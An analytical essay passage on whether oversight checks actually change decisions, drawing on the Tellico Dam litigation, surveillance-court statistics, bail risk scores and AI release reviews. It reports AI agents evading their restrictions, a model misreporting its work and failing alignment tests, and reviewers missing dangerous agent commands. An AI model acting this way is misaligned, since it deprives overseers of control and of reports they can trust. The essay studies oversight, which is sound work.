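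In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". Some of the best evidence for this was that the 1973 Act left out a phrase from a 1966 law, which had asked agencies to preserve habitat only as far as was "practicable and consistent with" their main purposes. In the terms used earlier for risk scores, the 1966 law set a penalty, which a valuable enough dam could outweigh, and the 1973 Act replaced it with a threshold.

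Burger also explained why a nearly finished dam could escape NEPA but not the Endangered Species Act. Late in a project, an agency may no longer have a meaningful chance to weigh benefits against harms, so a study would serve no purpose, but a ban on wiping out a species makes sense for as long as the species is alive.

TVA also argued that Congress had already approved the dam. Congress had funded it every year, and its appropriations committees had said in their reports that the Act didn't prevent its completion. The Court refused to treat this as an exemption, because committee reports are not law and members voting on TVA's whole budget might not have known about the conflict. If Congress wanted to exempt Tellico from the Act, it would have to do so in a statute.

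### The committee's refusal

Congress first tried a general remedy, creating a committee in late 1978 that could exempt projects from the ban. The committee had six senior federal officials and a representative of the affected state, and an exemption needed five of the seven votes. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), to grant an exemption the committee had to find that the project had no "reasonable and prudent" alternative, that its benefits clearly outweighed those of any course that would conserve the species, and that it was in the public interest.

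After the Supreme Court's ruling, TVA had prepared a report on two options. It could fill the reservoir, or it could remove part of the dam and develop the valley around a free-flowing river. The committee's staff estimated the value of each in millions of dollars a year:

| Option | Benefits | Remaining costs, including land | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 6.5 | 7.2 | −0.7 |
| Free-flowing river | 5.1 | 6.2 | −1.1 |

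On 23 January 1979 all seven members voted against an exemption. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economic adviser, said that the project was 95% complete and that, even counting only the cost of finishing it, "it doesn't pay" (transcript, Department of the Interior, 1979).

Schultze's remark depended on a debatable charge of about $4 million a year for land that TVA could otherwise have sold. Without that charge, the reservoir would have shown a profit. The vote was easier to defend, because the law required a comparison and the staff charged both options for land. The reservoir came out ahead by only $0.4 million a year, excluding the fish and the valley's archaeological sites, so its benefits did not "clearly outweigh" the alternative's. *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* (2011) concludes that economics counted for more in the decision than concern for the fish.

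The ban had also produced a better study of alternatives than the study law had. A staff member told the committee that the river plan was surprisingly well developed, given that TVA had been proposing the reservoir for two decades. In 1973 TVA had little reason to work hard on an alternative because it expected to finish the dam anyway, but by 1978 it might have needed one.

The committee also ruled that morning on Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming that would have taken water from a river system where some of the last 115 or so wild whooping cranes rested on their migration. Nebraska and two conservation groups had sued and won. The builders then agreed to limit their water use, release set amounts from the reservoir and pay $7.5 million into a fund for the cranes' habitat. The committee exempted Grayrocks on condition that they kept to the agreement. The ban changed how the dam would operate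 but did not prevent the dam.

Cecil Andrus, the Secretary of the Interior, said agencies had consulted his department under the Act more than 5,000 times, and all but one or two cases had ended without anyone needing an exemption. So the ban rarely stopped a project outright. The figure doesn't show how often the ban changed a project, because many of those projects may never have threatened a species.

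### Congress's exemption

Tellico's supporters then added an exemption for the dam to a spending bill for energy and water projects. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, complained in *Tellico Dam* (1979), its record of the House vote, that the clause first passed by voice vote, without debate and without most members knowing about it. The Senate voted in July to remove the clause, but the House insisted on keeping it. The League's *Endangered Species* (1979) records that the Senate accepted the exemption on 10 September by 48 votes to 44. Carter signed the bill on 25 September, although his administration had opposed the exemption.

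In *Public Law 96-69* (1979), the U.S. Congress directed TVA to complete and operate the dam "notwithstanding" the Endangered Species Act "or any other law". TVA closed the gates that November.

If the League is right, the override began with as little public notice as one of Mulloy's waivers. It had to become public because the Supreme Court had ruled out an implied exemption. The final text names the dam and identifies the Act that Congress was setting aside, and voters could find out how each senator had voted. Nobody faces that kind of scrutiny when an agency reads a study and proceeds anyway.

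The ban delayed the dam for about 32 months, from the appeals court's decision to Carter's signature. That is only 11 months longer than the halt under NEPA. More importantly, TVA ended the NEPA halt itself by finishing the required study, while the ban stopped the dam until a majority in both houses of Congress voted to let it proceed.

### What a study duty can still do

The Supreme Court spelled out the limits of NEPA in a case about a ski resort. The US Forest Service had approved a permit for the resort on 3,900 acres of national forest in Washington's Methow Valley, where a herd of migratory deer lived. The agency's impact statement outlined ways to reduce the harm but contained no complete plan. An appeals court demanded such a plan and a worst-case analysis.

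In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. According to LexPlug's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, an agency must discuss ways to reduce the harm but has no duty under NEPA to adopt them. NEPA would have allowed the Forest Service to issue the permit even if it had predicted the loss of the entire herd. NEPA therefore works like the logging rule, as do the state AI laws that mainly require developers to publish and report.

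Yet a required study can change a project before the agency makes its final decision. An official who must publish the alternatives may drop a plan that would look bad beside them. Opponents learn about the harm in time to organise, and the threat of a lawsuit makes a careless study risky. Some of this happened at Tellico, where the judge who halted the dam in 1972 noted that the river was probably home to at least one of seven rare or endangered fish, more than a year before Etnier found the snail darter.

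Tellico is also a harsh test of NEPA, because TVA had started building before the law existed. A study should have more influence while a project is still being designed, but that influence is hard to measure. If an engineer moves a road away from a marsh in the first draft to avoid trouble later, the original route may never appear in the published study.

The threat of a lawsuit has since weakened. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the agency's study for neglecting the effects of related projects at either end of the line. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices held that the agency did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time and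 place, and that judges owe agencies substantial deference. Judges should accept an agency's choices about a study's scope and detail if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*.

The remedy for a faulty study may matter more to whether studies bind anyone. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a court need not always suspend an approval while the agency corrects the study. Delay was the only penalty that NEPA imposed on TVA. An agency that expects to keep building while it revises its report has less reason to get the report right the first time. The Supreme Court's decision might not have helped TVA in 1972, because TVA was denying that it owed a study at all, but it would help an agency that had done a mediocre one.

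### The case against a rigid ban

Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting in the Tellico case, thought the majority's reading of the Endangered Species Act was absurd. The lawyer for the dam's opponents had conceded in court that the Act would apply to the Grand Coulee Dam, a huge power station that had been running for decades, if its operation endangered a newly found species. A federal official had estimated that some 200,000 species might need listing. A ban without exceptions applies equally to a dam that isn't worth finishing and one that powers a region.

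Powell also predicted that Congress would step in and that the lawsuit would probably backfire on the people who brought it. He was right about Congress, which loosened the Act within months and exempted Tellico the next year. Lawmakers may weaken or repeal a rule that forces a very unpopular result. But the looser rule was still binding, since the committee applied it and refused to exempt the dam. Giving officials a narrow, demanding way to grant exceptions answers much of Powell's objection without reducing the ban to a requirement to study the harm.

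Later findings about the fish have given critics more arguments. TVA had moved some snail darters to the nearby Hiwassee River, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1979) reported that TVA's biologists expected them to survive there, though its own biologists were not convinced. TVA's biologists turned out to be closer to the truth. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* notes that the government later changed the fish's status from endangered to threatened, and in 2022 it removed the fish from the list of endangered and threatened species. In 2025, a team that included the Yale biologist Thomas Near argued from genetic and anatomical evidence that the snail darter is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, a fish biologists already knew, and was never a separate species.

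If Near's team is right, the most famous use of the Act depended on a mistake in classification. This is a weakness of thresholds, because an error in a yes-or-no finding has serious consequences when so much depends on it. But the mistake might not have changed the outcome. An official quoted by the Supreme Court said the Act also covered subspecies and populations, so the dam's opponents could have asked the government to list the fish as one of these.

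In 1978, no one knew whether the transplanted snail darters could live and breed in the Hiwassee, and Etnier and the Fish and Wildlife Service thought it would take 5 to 15 years to find out. Waiting would have delayed a reservoir that was barely worth filling, but closing the gates too soon might have destroyed the only known population.

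## How to measure whether a check changes decisions

Cecil Andrus could count 5,000 consultations under the Endangered Species Act, but not the projects that agencies had changed because of them. Measuring the influence of any check is difficult for the same reason. To put the decision-change rate as a formula, write A₁ for the action an organisation takes with the check in place and A₀ for the action it would have taken without it. Over N cases,

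decision-change rate = (number of cases where A₁ ≠ A₀) / N.

A log records the decision made with the check in place for every case, but never the decision that would have been made without it. An entry that reads "reviewed, approved, released" looks the same whether the reviewer thought hard and agreed or just clicked. Even a "blocked" entry doesn't prove that the check changed the decision, because a manager might have cancelled that release anyway.

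### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest substitute is the override rate, the share of proposals that a reviewer rejects or changes. It treats each proposal as A₀, which is wrong when people write proposals with the reviewer in mind.

Suppose a company plans 100 releases, 20 of them faulty, and would release all 100 if it had no review board. Its engineers fear the board, so they repair 12 of the faulty releases and drop 5 before the meeting. The board sees 95 releases and blocks 2 of the 3 faulty ones that remain. Its override rate is about 2%, but it has changed 19 of the 100 decisions.

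Defenders of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court make this argument about its approval figures. The court rules on government requests for intelligence surveillance and searches, usually with only the government present. Press reports often cited an approval rate above 99%. In letters to senators, Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, objected that this figure covers only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days ahead. A court lawyer questions the government about it and says which way the judge is leaning. The government may then change the application or drop it. Over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes that resulted from the court's questions or actions.

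The US Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress the figures for 2025 counted both ways:

| What is counted | Total | Changed or refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final applications that included electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 | 3% |
| Proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 100 | 39% |
| Final applications for business records | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Proposed applications for business records | 3 | 3 | 100% |

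The court modified 82 of the 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. These counts include drafts that the government withdrew after learning the court would refuse them.

The 39% figure is probably closer to the decision-change rate than the 3% figure is, but it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it leaves out requests that the government never drafted because it expected a refusal. It could be too high because the government might have made some of the changes itself before filing, and because an applicant who expects cuts can ask for more than it needs. Walton conceded that deciding whether the court alone caused a change can be "a judgment call".

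A count of changes also doesn't show how much they mattered. In a press release, *FISA Court* (2013), Senator Dianne Feinstein took the 24.4% as proof that the court was not a rubber stamp. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted by CIO, called the number "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was objecting to. Vladeck has the better argument, because according to Walton, a judge might shorten an authorisation or might only require the government to file extra reports, and the 24.4% doesn't separate the two. A check could make many corrections, all of them trivial. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases.

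An override rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many cases deserved an override. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, but most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The website Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read the plans but approve the requests by reflex. That may be right, but plans may also contain more to disagree with.

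An approval rate can also hide corrections. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after fixing its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, but the reviewer is still preventing errors. Jarmak recommends recording every proposal, including those that people modified, abandoned or left to time out.

### Sixty reviews and no blocks

Suppose a board has reviewed 60 releases and blocked none. If each release had the same independent chance b of a block, the chance of seeing no blocks would be (1 − b)^60. This falls to 5% when b is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the blocking rate is about 5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.)

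The blocking rate depends on how many releases deserve blocking as well as on how good the board is. If a share d deserve it, and the board catches a share c of those and never blocks a good release, then b = dc:

| Share that deserve blocking (d) | Share of those caught (c) | Chance of no blocks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 100% | 55% |

The clean record is fairly strong evidence against the case where a tenth of releases are faulty and the board catches half of them. But it can't distinguish a nearly useless board with risky releases from a perfect board with safer ones. A longer log wouldn't help, because the board would block 1% of releases in both cases.

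*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, proposes comparing the operator's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs is not reviewing. This rule is sound over thousands of cases, but with only 60 cases and a 1% error rate, a perfect reviewer would more likely than not have nothing to override.

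The 5% bound also applies only to blocks. The board in the earlier example changed 17 decisions before its meeting began, and it could have done so without ever blocking a release.

### Planting known-bad cases

The most direct way to measure c is to submit cases the check should stop and count how many get through. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance this way. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the marketplace approved all four fictitious people who applied in October 2024. The marketplace sometimes asked for documents to support their identity, citizenship or income. GAO sent none, and the applicants got coverage anyway. In September 2025, 18 of 20 fictitious applicants still had coverage.

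The marketplace might have passed a test of whether it noticed missing documents, but GAO also checked whether it acted on them. The test was small, and GAO warns against generalising from it. A marketplace that caught half of all such applicants would still miss all four applicants in a test of four about 6% of the time.

Planted cases also help explain the 97% approval rate for Claude Code. In tests that Hyrax describes, people caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 attempts, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Planting cases only at the start would therefore have given a catch rate about three times the later one. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using this comparison to justify making the classifier the default, so it had some interest in the result.

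Catch rates depend heavily on which cases the tester plants, so a catch rate means little without a description of those cases. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who relied on approving actions as they came up stopped 142 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw. That is about 60%, more than four times the share stopped in the Claude Code tests.

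The method needs realistic faults, reviewers who can't tell which cases are fake, and a safe way to withdraw any case that gets through. It suits insurance claims and code changes, but works much less well for a board that reviews three large releases a year, because the members would recognise a fake at once. It also tests only for faults that somebody thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before April 2025, so it probably wouldn't have planted a sycophantic model either.

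### Rerunning decisions with a different result

A more complete test changes the check's result and keeps everything else about the case the same. This is easy with software because an engineer can rerun the same case. Jarmak advises testing timeouts and expired approvals as well as rejections.

People remember cases they have already decided, so researchers randomise across cases instead of testing the same case with and without the check. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave a judge a risk assessment in some bail cases and withheld it in others, essentially at random. The assessment used nine factors, mainly prior convictions and missed court dates, and included a recommendation the judge could ignore. With enough cases, other differences between the groups average out, so the remaining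 difference in the judge's decisions is the effect of the assessment.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial in Utah, where judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the materials the judges had seen. That would be much harder after a hearing, where a judge also reacts to how people speak and behave.

Even a perfect trial can only give a range for the decision-change rate. Suppose judges release 70% of defendants when they see a score and 65% when they don't. The score changed at least 5% of decisions. It may have changed far more, because these are net figures, like the ones from Kentucky, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the 30% detained with the score and the 35% detained without it would be entirely different people, the rate is 65%. Analyzing low-risk and high-risk defendants separately can narrow the range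 if the score pushes decisions about the two groups in opposite directions.

Withholding a check from real cases is hard to defend where a missed danger could kill someone. An organisation can use old cases instead, but reviewers may behave differently when they know nothing depends on their answer. Randomising case by case also fails to measure deterrence, because everyone knows the check exists even when it skips a particular case. Measuring deterrence requires comparing organisations or periods with and without the check, as in Stevenson's study of Kentucky before and after its bail law, but other differences between them make the check's effect harder to isolate.

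### Looking for a jump at the threshold

When a rule ties an action to a threshold score, outsiders can sometimes measure its effect on decisions without an experiment. Cases just above and just below the threshold should carry nearly the same real risk, so a sharp difference in how an organisation treats them probably comes from the rule. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

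Suppose a company is supposed to suspend any account with a risk score of 70 or more. It suspends 24 of 200 accounts that score 68 or 69, and 122 of 200 that score 70 or 71. The suspension rate jumps from 12% to 61%, a difference of 49 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8. A two-point rise in risk score could hardly explain that. If the rate had risen only from 12% to 14%, the threshold would have had little effect on suspensions.

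The test needs a numerical score, a stated threshold and hundreds of cases near that threshold. There are too few reviews of new frontier models to use it on them. Its result also holds only near the threshold, since a company might follow the rule strictly at a score of 71 but waive it for a valuable customer at 95.

The test fails if people can move cases across the threshold. A manager who wants to avoid a suspension may find a reason to rescore a 71 as a 69, and the accounts on either side are then no longer alike. An unusually large number of cases just under the threshold is a warning sign that this has happened.

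Categories can shift in the same way. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) follows entries in the US government's public list of its AI systems from year to year. Of 272 uses that agencies classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025. Agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those 44 uses, and for most of them gave either no reason for the change or a template sentence. Some of the changes may be legitimate, because the government had merged two categories into one. But someone who compared only how agencies treated high-impact and other uses in 2025 wouldn't see that the 44 had been reclassified.

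### Reconstructing a recent case

Rare decisions need a different method. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes that an examiner pick one recent case and ask the organisation to rebuild it from its records, perhaps within 72 hours. The file should show what information came in, what the system produced, what people changed, what action followed and when each of these happened. It should also identify the version of the system in use and the person responsible. An organisation that can't produce the file has a gap to fix and should face a second drill, though it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

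The Justice Department's inspector general did something similar on a larger scale with applications to the surveillance court. FBI agents must keep a file with a document to support every factual claim in an application, and a supervisor must check the file and sign a form. The inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) covers 29 applications that the court had approved. The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of them, and auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in each of the other 25. The Justice Department later told the court about 209 errors, four of which it considered material.

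A high modification rate is evidence only about the problems a reviewer can see. The court's judges rely on the government's assurance that its facts are right, so they can revise a large share of applications and still approve ones with factual mistakes like these.

The auditors also ran into the main limit of the method. A signature was generally the only trace of the supervisor's review, so they couldn't assess how thorough it had been. They could only say that more than 400 errors and unsupported statements in 29 applications raised serious questions about it. A better file would have shown what the supervisor looked at and when, but not what the FBI would have submitted without a supervisor. The examiner should also choose the case at random, because an organisation that picks its own will probably pick a tidy one.

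### The survey of 1,757 federal AI deployments

Outsiders rarely have the access that these tests need, so they often count the checks that organisations report. In *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, dos Santos and Mosconi (2026) did this for 1,757 deployments in the federal AI inventory. They also studied a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and a database of AI incidents. Most deployments reported approval by an internal review, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. Sorting systems by risk didn't close the gap. Dos Santos and Mosconi call this pattern "governance theater".

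They also found that internal approvals were associated with more deployment, and substantive safeguards with less. We would expect this if approvals rarely stopped deployment and safeguards sometimes did. But agencies may also seek approval only once a system is ready to launch, and riskier systems may need both more safeguards and more time. Inventory answers alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

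The data have other weaknesses. Agencies describe their own systems, and Das and colleagues note that agencies had to answer some safeguard questions only for certain uses, so a blank may mean that no answer was required. Agencies' reporting habits also affect the data. On four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both 2024 and 2025, one agency supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

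The inventory lists systems that agencies use or plan to use, so it may also leave out proposals that reviewers stopped early, which would show that the reviewers were strict. Most of the listed systems would have approval however strict the reviewers were. The study is good evidence that agencies report approvals much more often than safeguards, but it doesn't show how often either changes a decision.

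### Why a tamper-proof log is not enough

An organisation may answer doubts about its reviewers by offering a log that nobody can secretly alter. In a common design, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch. Such a log can prove that the system wrote "approved, 14:02:07" at the time, but not that the person who approved the case read any of it.

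Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, distinguishes a record's integrity from whether it contains the information needed to answer a particular question. For example, whether a human could have intervened depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action at that moment and enough time to use it. A plain log of actions, times and permissions contains neither fact, so the answer can't be worked out from it. The organisation would have to record who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had to use it.

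Janssen presents this condition as necessary but not sufficient, since people can fill in a well-designed record dishonestly. He plans an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases from different kinds of record, but has not reported results. The argument about missing facts doesn't depend on an experiment, though how often real logs lack those facts is an open question.

Even a full record of reviewers' authority and the time they spent shows only that they could have exercised judgement. Logs are more useful for showing that they couldn't have. If Cigna's doctors really averaged 1.2 seconds per denial, they can't have read the files. An average of ten minutes would be weaker evidence that they had reviewed the files carefully, because a reviewer can leave a case open on the screen while doing something else.

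*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This judgement serves as a rough A₀ for each case. If a reviewer writes "release", then sees a high risk rating and blocks the case, the rating probably changed the decision. The method takes extra time on every case, and it could make a check look less influential than it normally is, because reviewers may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down.

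## What the cases share, where they differ, and what makes a check binding

Planted cases and randomised trials can reveal that a check changes nothing, but they don't explain why. For that, it helps to compare checks that changed decisions with checks that didn't:

| Case | What someone recorded | Who could act | What followed | What drove the decision | Where the check held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
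| OpenAI's release reviews | Testers' unease about GPT-4o; GPT-6.1 Astra's poor alignment tests | OpenAI's managers | Launch and rollback in 2025; cancellation in 2026 | User approval in 2025; less clear in 2026 | Failed in 2025, held in 2026 |
| Flagged ChatGPT conversations | Self-harm scores; violent posts | OpenAI's staff and leaders | No known human review for Adam Raine; a ban but no police call before Tumbler Ridge | A standard of "imminent" harm for police referrals | Failed to bring in anyone outside OpenAI |
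| Alerts about OpenAI's agents | Agents evading their restrictions | Responders, whose power was unclear in June | The test continued in June; training paused in September | Release schedule, according to employees | Failed in June, held late in September |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Dangerous abilities that tests could not rule out | Executives and boards | Stronger safeguards; Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Competition | Held for safeguards, failed for pausing |
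| Cigna and Kentucky | Doctors' signatures; bail scores | Doctors; judges | Denials in batches; a shift in bail terms that half faded | Speed and cost; judges' habits | Apparently failed at Cigna, held for a while in Kentucky |
| Challenger | A launch constraint | Lawrence Mulloy | A waiver for every flight | Past damage and the flight schedule | Failed at the waiver |
| Tellico Dam | Environmental harm; danger to the snail darter | Courts, then Congress | Halts of 21 and about 32 months | TVA's wish to finish the dam | The ban held until Congress lifted it |

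Poor detection was the main problem in only two of these cases. Cigna's process did not flag mistaken denials, and OpenAI had no test for flattery in 2025. In most of the other failures, someone had described the danger while there was still time to act. Roger Boisjoly, for example, named the joint whose failure later destroyed Challenger.

The cases differ most in who could set the check aside. Mulloy could waive his constraint alone, without telling his superiors. Anthropic's board could drop the promise to pause by its ordinary procedure, though it had to announce the change. Setting aside the Endangered Species Act took a majority in both houses of Congress.

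How much a company had to give up to follow the check also mattered. Anthropic had been preparing its stronger safeguards for months when Claude Opus 4 needed them, so it gave up little by following the threshold. But this doesn't explain every case. In September 2026, OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra and 11 days of frontier training though no outsider forced it to, albeit under heavy public scrutiny.

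Seven cases are too few to estimate how often any condition matters, and most of them are well documented only because something went wrong. They are more useful for showing that a condition isn't strictly necessary, because one check that worked without it is enough.

### What a check cannot work without

A condition is necessary if the check would fail without it even when everyone involved is conscientious and wants to avoid harm. If conscientious people could make up for its absence, the condition is helpful but not necessary.

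By this standard, a check needs a measure of risk that is at least partly independent of what the decision already maximises. GPT-4o's A/B test could show only that users were pleased, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's reviewers had separate tests of honesty.

The result also has to arrive while someone can still change the action. OpenAI's responders acted within hours on the alert of 19 July 2026, but the agents had finished with Hugging Face six days earlier. As Jarmak points out, a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only document what happened. But many actions become irreversible gradually, as the Tellico Dam project did while TVA kept spending.

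Whoever judges a case needs enough time and information to tell whether it is dangerous. Cigna's doctors reportedly had 1.2 seconds per case, without the patient's file, while the outside doctor who read Nick van Terheyden's file saw that his test had been necessary. Software needs far less time but still needs the right input. In Adam Raine's case, according to his family's lawyers, that was the whole conversation.

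Finally, the result must reach someone with the power to stop the action. Challenger's launch director, Gene Thomas, had that power and later testified that he would have used it, but nobody told him what Thiokol's engineers had recommended.

### What keeps a check binding under pressure

Conscientious people sometimes make a check binding without the remaining conditions. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without having published any limit on how often a model may misreport its work. But a check that relies on someone's resolve may fail under pressure, and the following conditions reduce that reliance.

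One thing that makes a check binding is a stated action for each result. Anthropic's policy specified which safeguards a model needed if tests could not clear it, and Opus 4 got them. OpenAI allegedly flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages without setting any score that would require an employee to review them. The stated action must also be able to prevent the harm, which a ban did not do at Tumbler Ridge.

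A company should also name the person with authority to order a stop before an emergency happens. Someone in the company always has this authority, but staff may not know who. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether a run was supposed to stop, and it continued for two and a half hours after the alert.

A default of stopping determines what to do when the evidence is incomplete. Challenger flew when Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, whereas Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards when it could not prove that the model was below its danger threshold. This default suits decisions where a delay would do much less harm than a missed danger.

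Waivers should be visible, take effort to obtain and come from someone other than the person who wants to proceed. Suppose a manager under pressure grants a waiver one time in ten. The chance of granting none over seven flights, the number from Mulloy's constraint to Challenger's last launch, is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If a second person who agrees just as often, but independently, must also approve each waiver, the chance rises to 0.99⁷, or 93%. That gain depends on the second person's independence. NASA headquarters heard about the O-ring damage in August 1985 and accepted the same reassurance that Mulloy had, so requiring its signature might have added little protection.

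An organisation that can rewrite its own threshold does not need a waiver. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the company had to meet it, whereas TVA could not change the Endangered Species Act. Some thresholds will need to change, because people who write them early often get them wrong. A company could require someone outside the project to approve any change, and apply the change only to models it has not started testing.

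These conditions are not strictly necessary, but a check can weaken without them. Kentucky's judges could waive the recommendation themselves by giving a reason, and more than half of the law's effect on money bail disappeared within five years. Where stopping is expensive and the same decision recurs, an organisation should treat an outside decision on waivers as close to necessary.

### An experiment with a named safety lead

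Most of the evidence for these conditions comes from accidents and lawsuits, where many things varied at once. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these conditions experimentally on teams of AI agents. The researchers gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model, and repeated each set-up about 30 times on each of five models.

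In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Doing both was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

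Teams chose worse than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. This binding check didn't reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager. Asking the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system didn't reliably help either. A group chat partly helped with two of the models.

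Naming one coder as safety lead worked much better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The manager could also write a safety document that set out what the whole system had to achieve:

| Set-up | Gain in sepsis cases caught over an ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
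| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

These figures pool the five models. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of them. Only the lead and document together reliably matched single agents.

The last column covers the reasons for the gain. Another model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it was failing to detect sick patients, and tried to fix it. Ordinary teams did all three less often. Once the researchers accounted for that, most of the single agent's advantage and most of the lead's disappeared. They attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who leave an emergency to one another. The statistics fit that explanation but can't prove it, since runs with more testing may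 have differed in other ways.

The most telling comparison is with teams where every coder was told to take personal responsibility for safety and to fix any problem, whoever had written the code. Those coders had much the same power as the lead, but the instruction did not reliably close the gap. Unlike them, the lead did not share the job with anyone.

A reviewer's authority to stop work can cover the wrong thing. A reviewer who can reject a single module may approve eight modules that are each sound but together make a dangerous program. Similarly, Mulloy's constraint covered the nozzle joint but left the field joint unrestricted.

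The pattern was weaker when the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between page views and avoiding misinformation. The gap ranged from 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. The lead and document together were again the most reliable remedy, though they closed only part of the gap for one model. All the agents were Claude models, and developers train such models to stay within their assigned task, so the effect may not be the same size in people.

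### Four conditions for a human overseer

Assuming that everyone is conscientious leaves out one way in which checks fail. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, include it. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

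- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it through, which someone exhausted or numbed by a dull job may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

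Causal power corresponds to stop authority and a result that arrives in time. It excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even if it is an unattractive one. Epistemic access corresponds to time, information and an independent measure of risk.

The cases also suggest that self-control and fitting intentions matter. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both keep hiring fair and invite only the best candidates, goals that may conflict when fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Mulloy had a similar conflict because he was responsible both for the constraint and for having the boosters ready to fly. Robert Lund changed his mind the night before the launch, after his boss told him to think like a manager. He had learned nothing new about the seals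 between nine and eleven o'clock, so his reversal looks more like a loss of self-control in this sense.

The framework is less useful for analysing waivers and thresholds because it assesses the overseer rather than the organisation. Even if an overseer meets all four conditions, a board can overrule them by raising the limit. That could be called a loss of causal power, but assessing the overseer alone would not predict it.

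Sterz and colleagues also point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it, even when they know they should. A waiver process should therefore require paperwork from whoever wants to proceed despite a warning, and stopping should take no more than a word.

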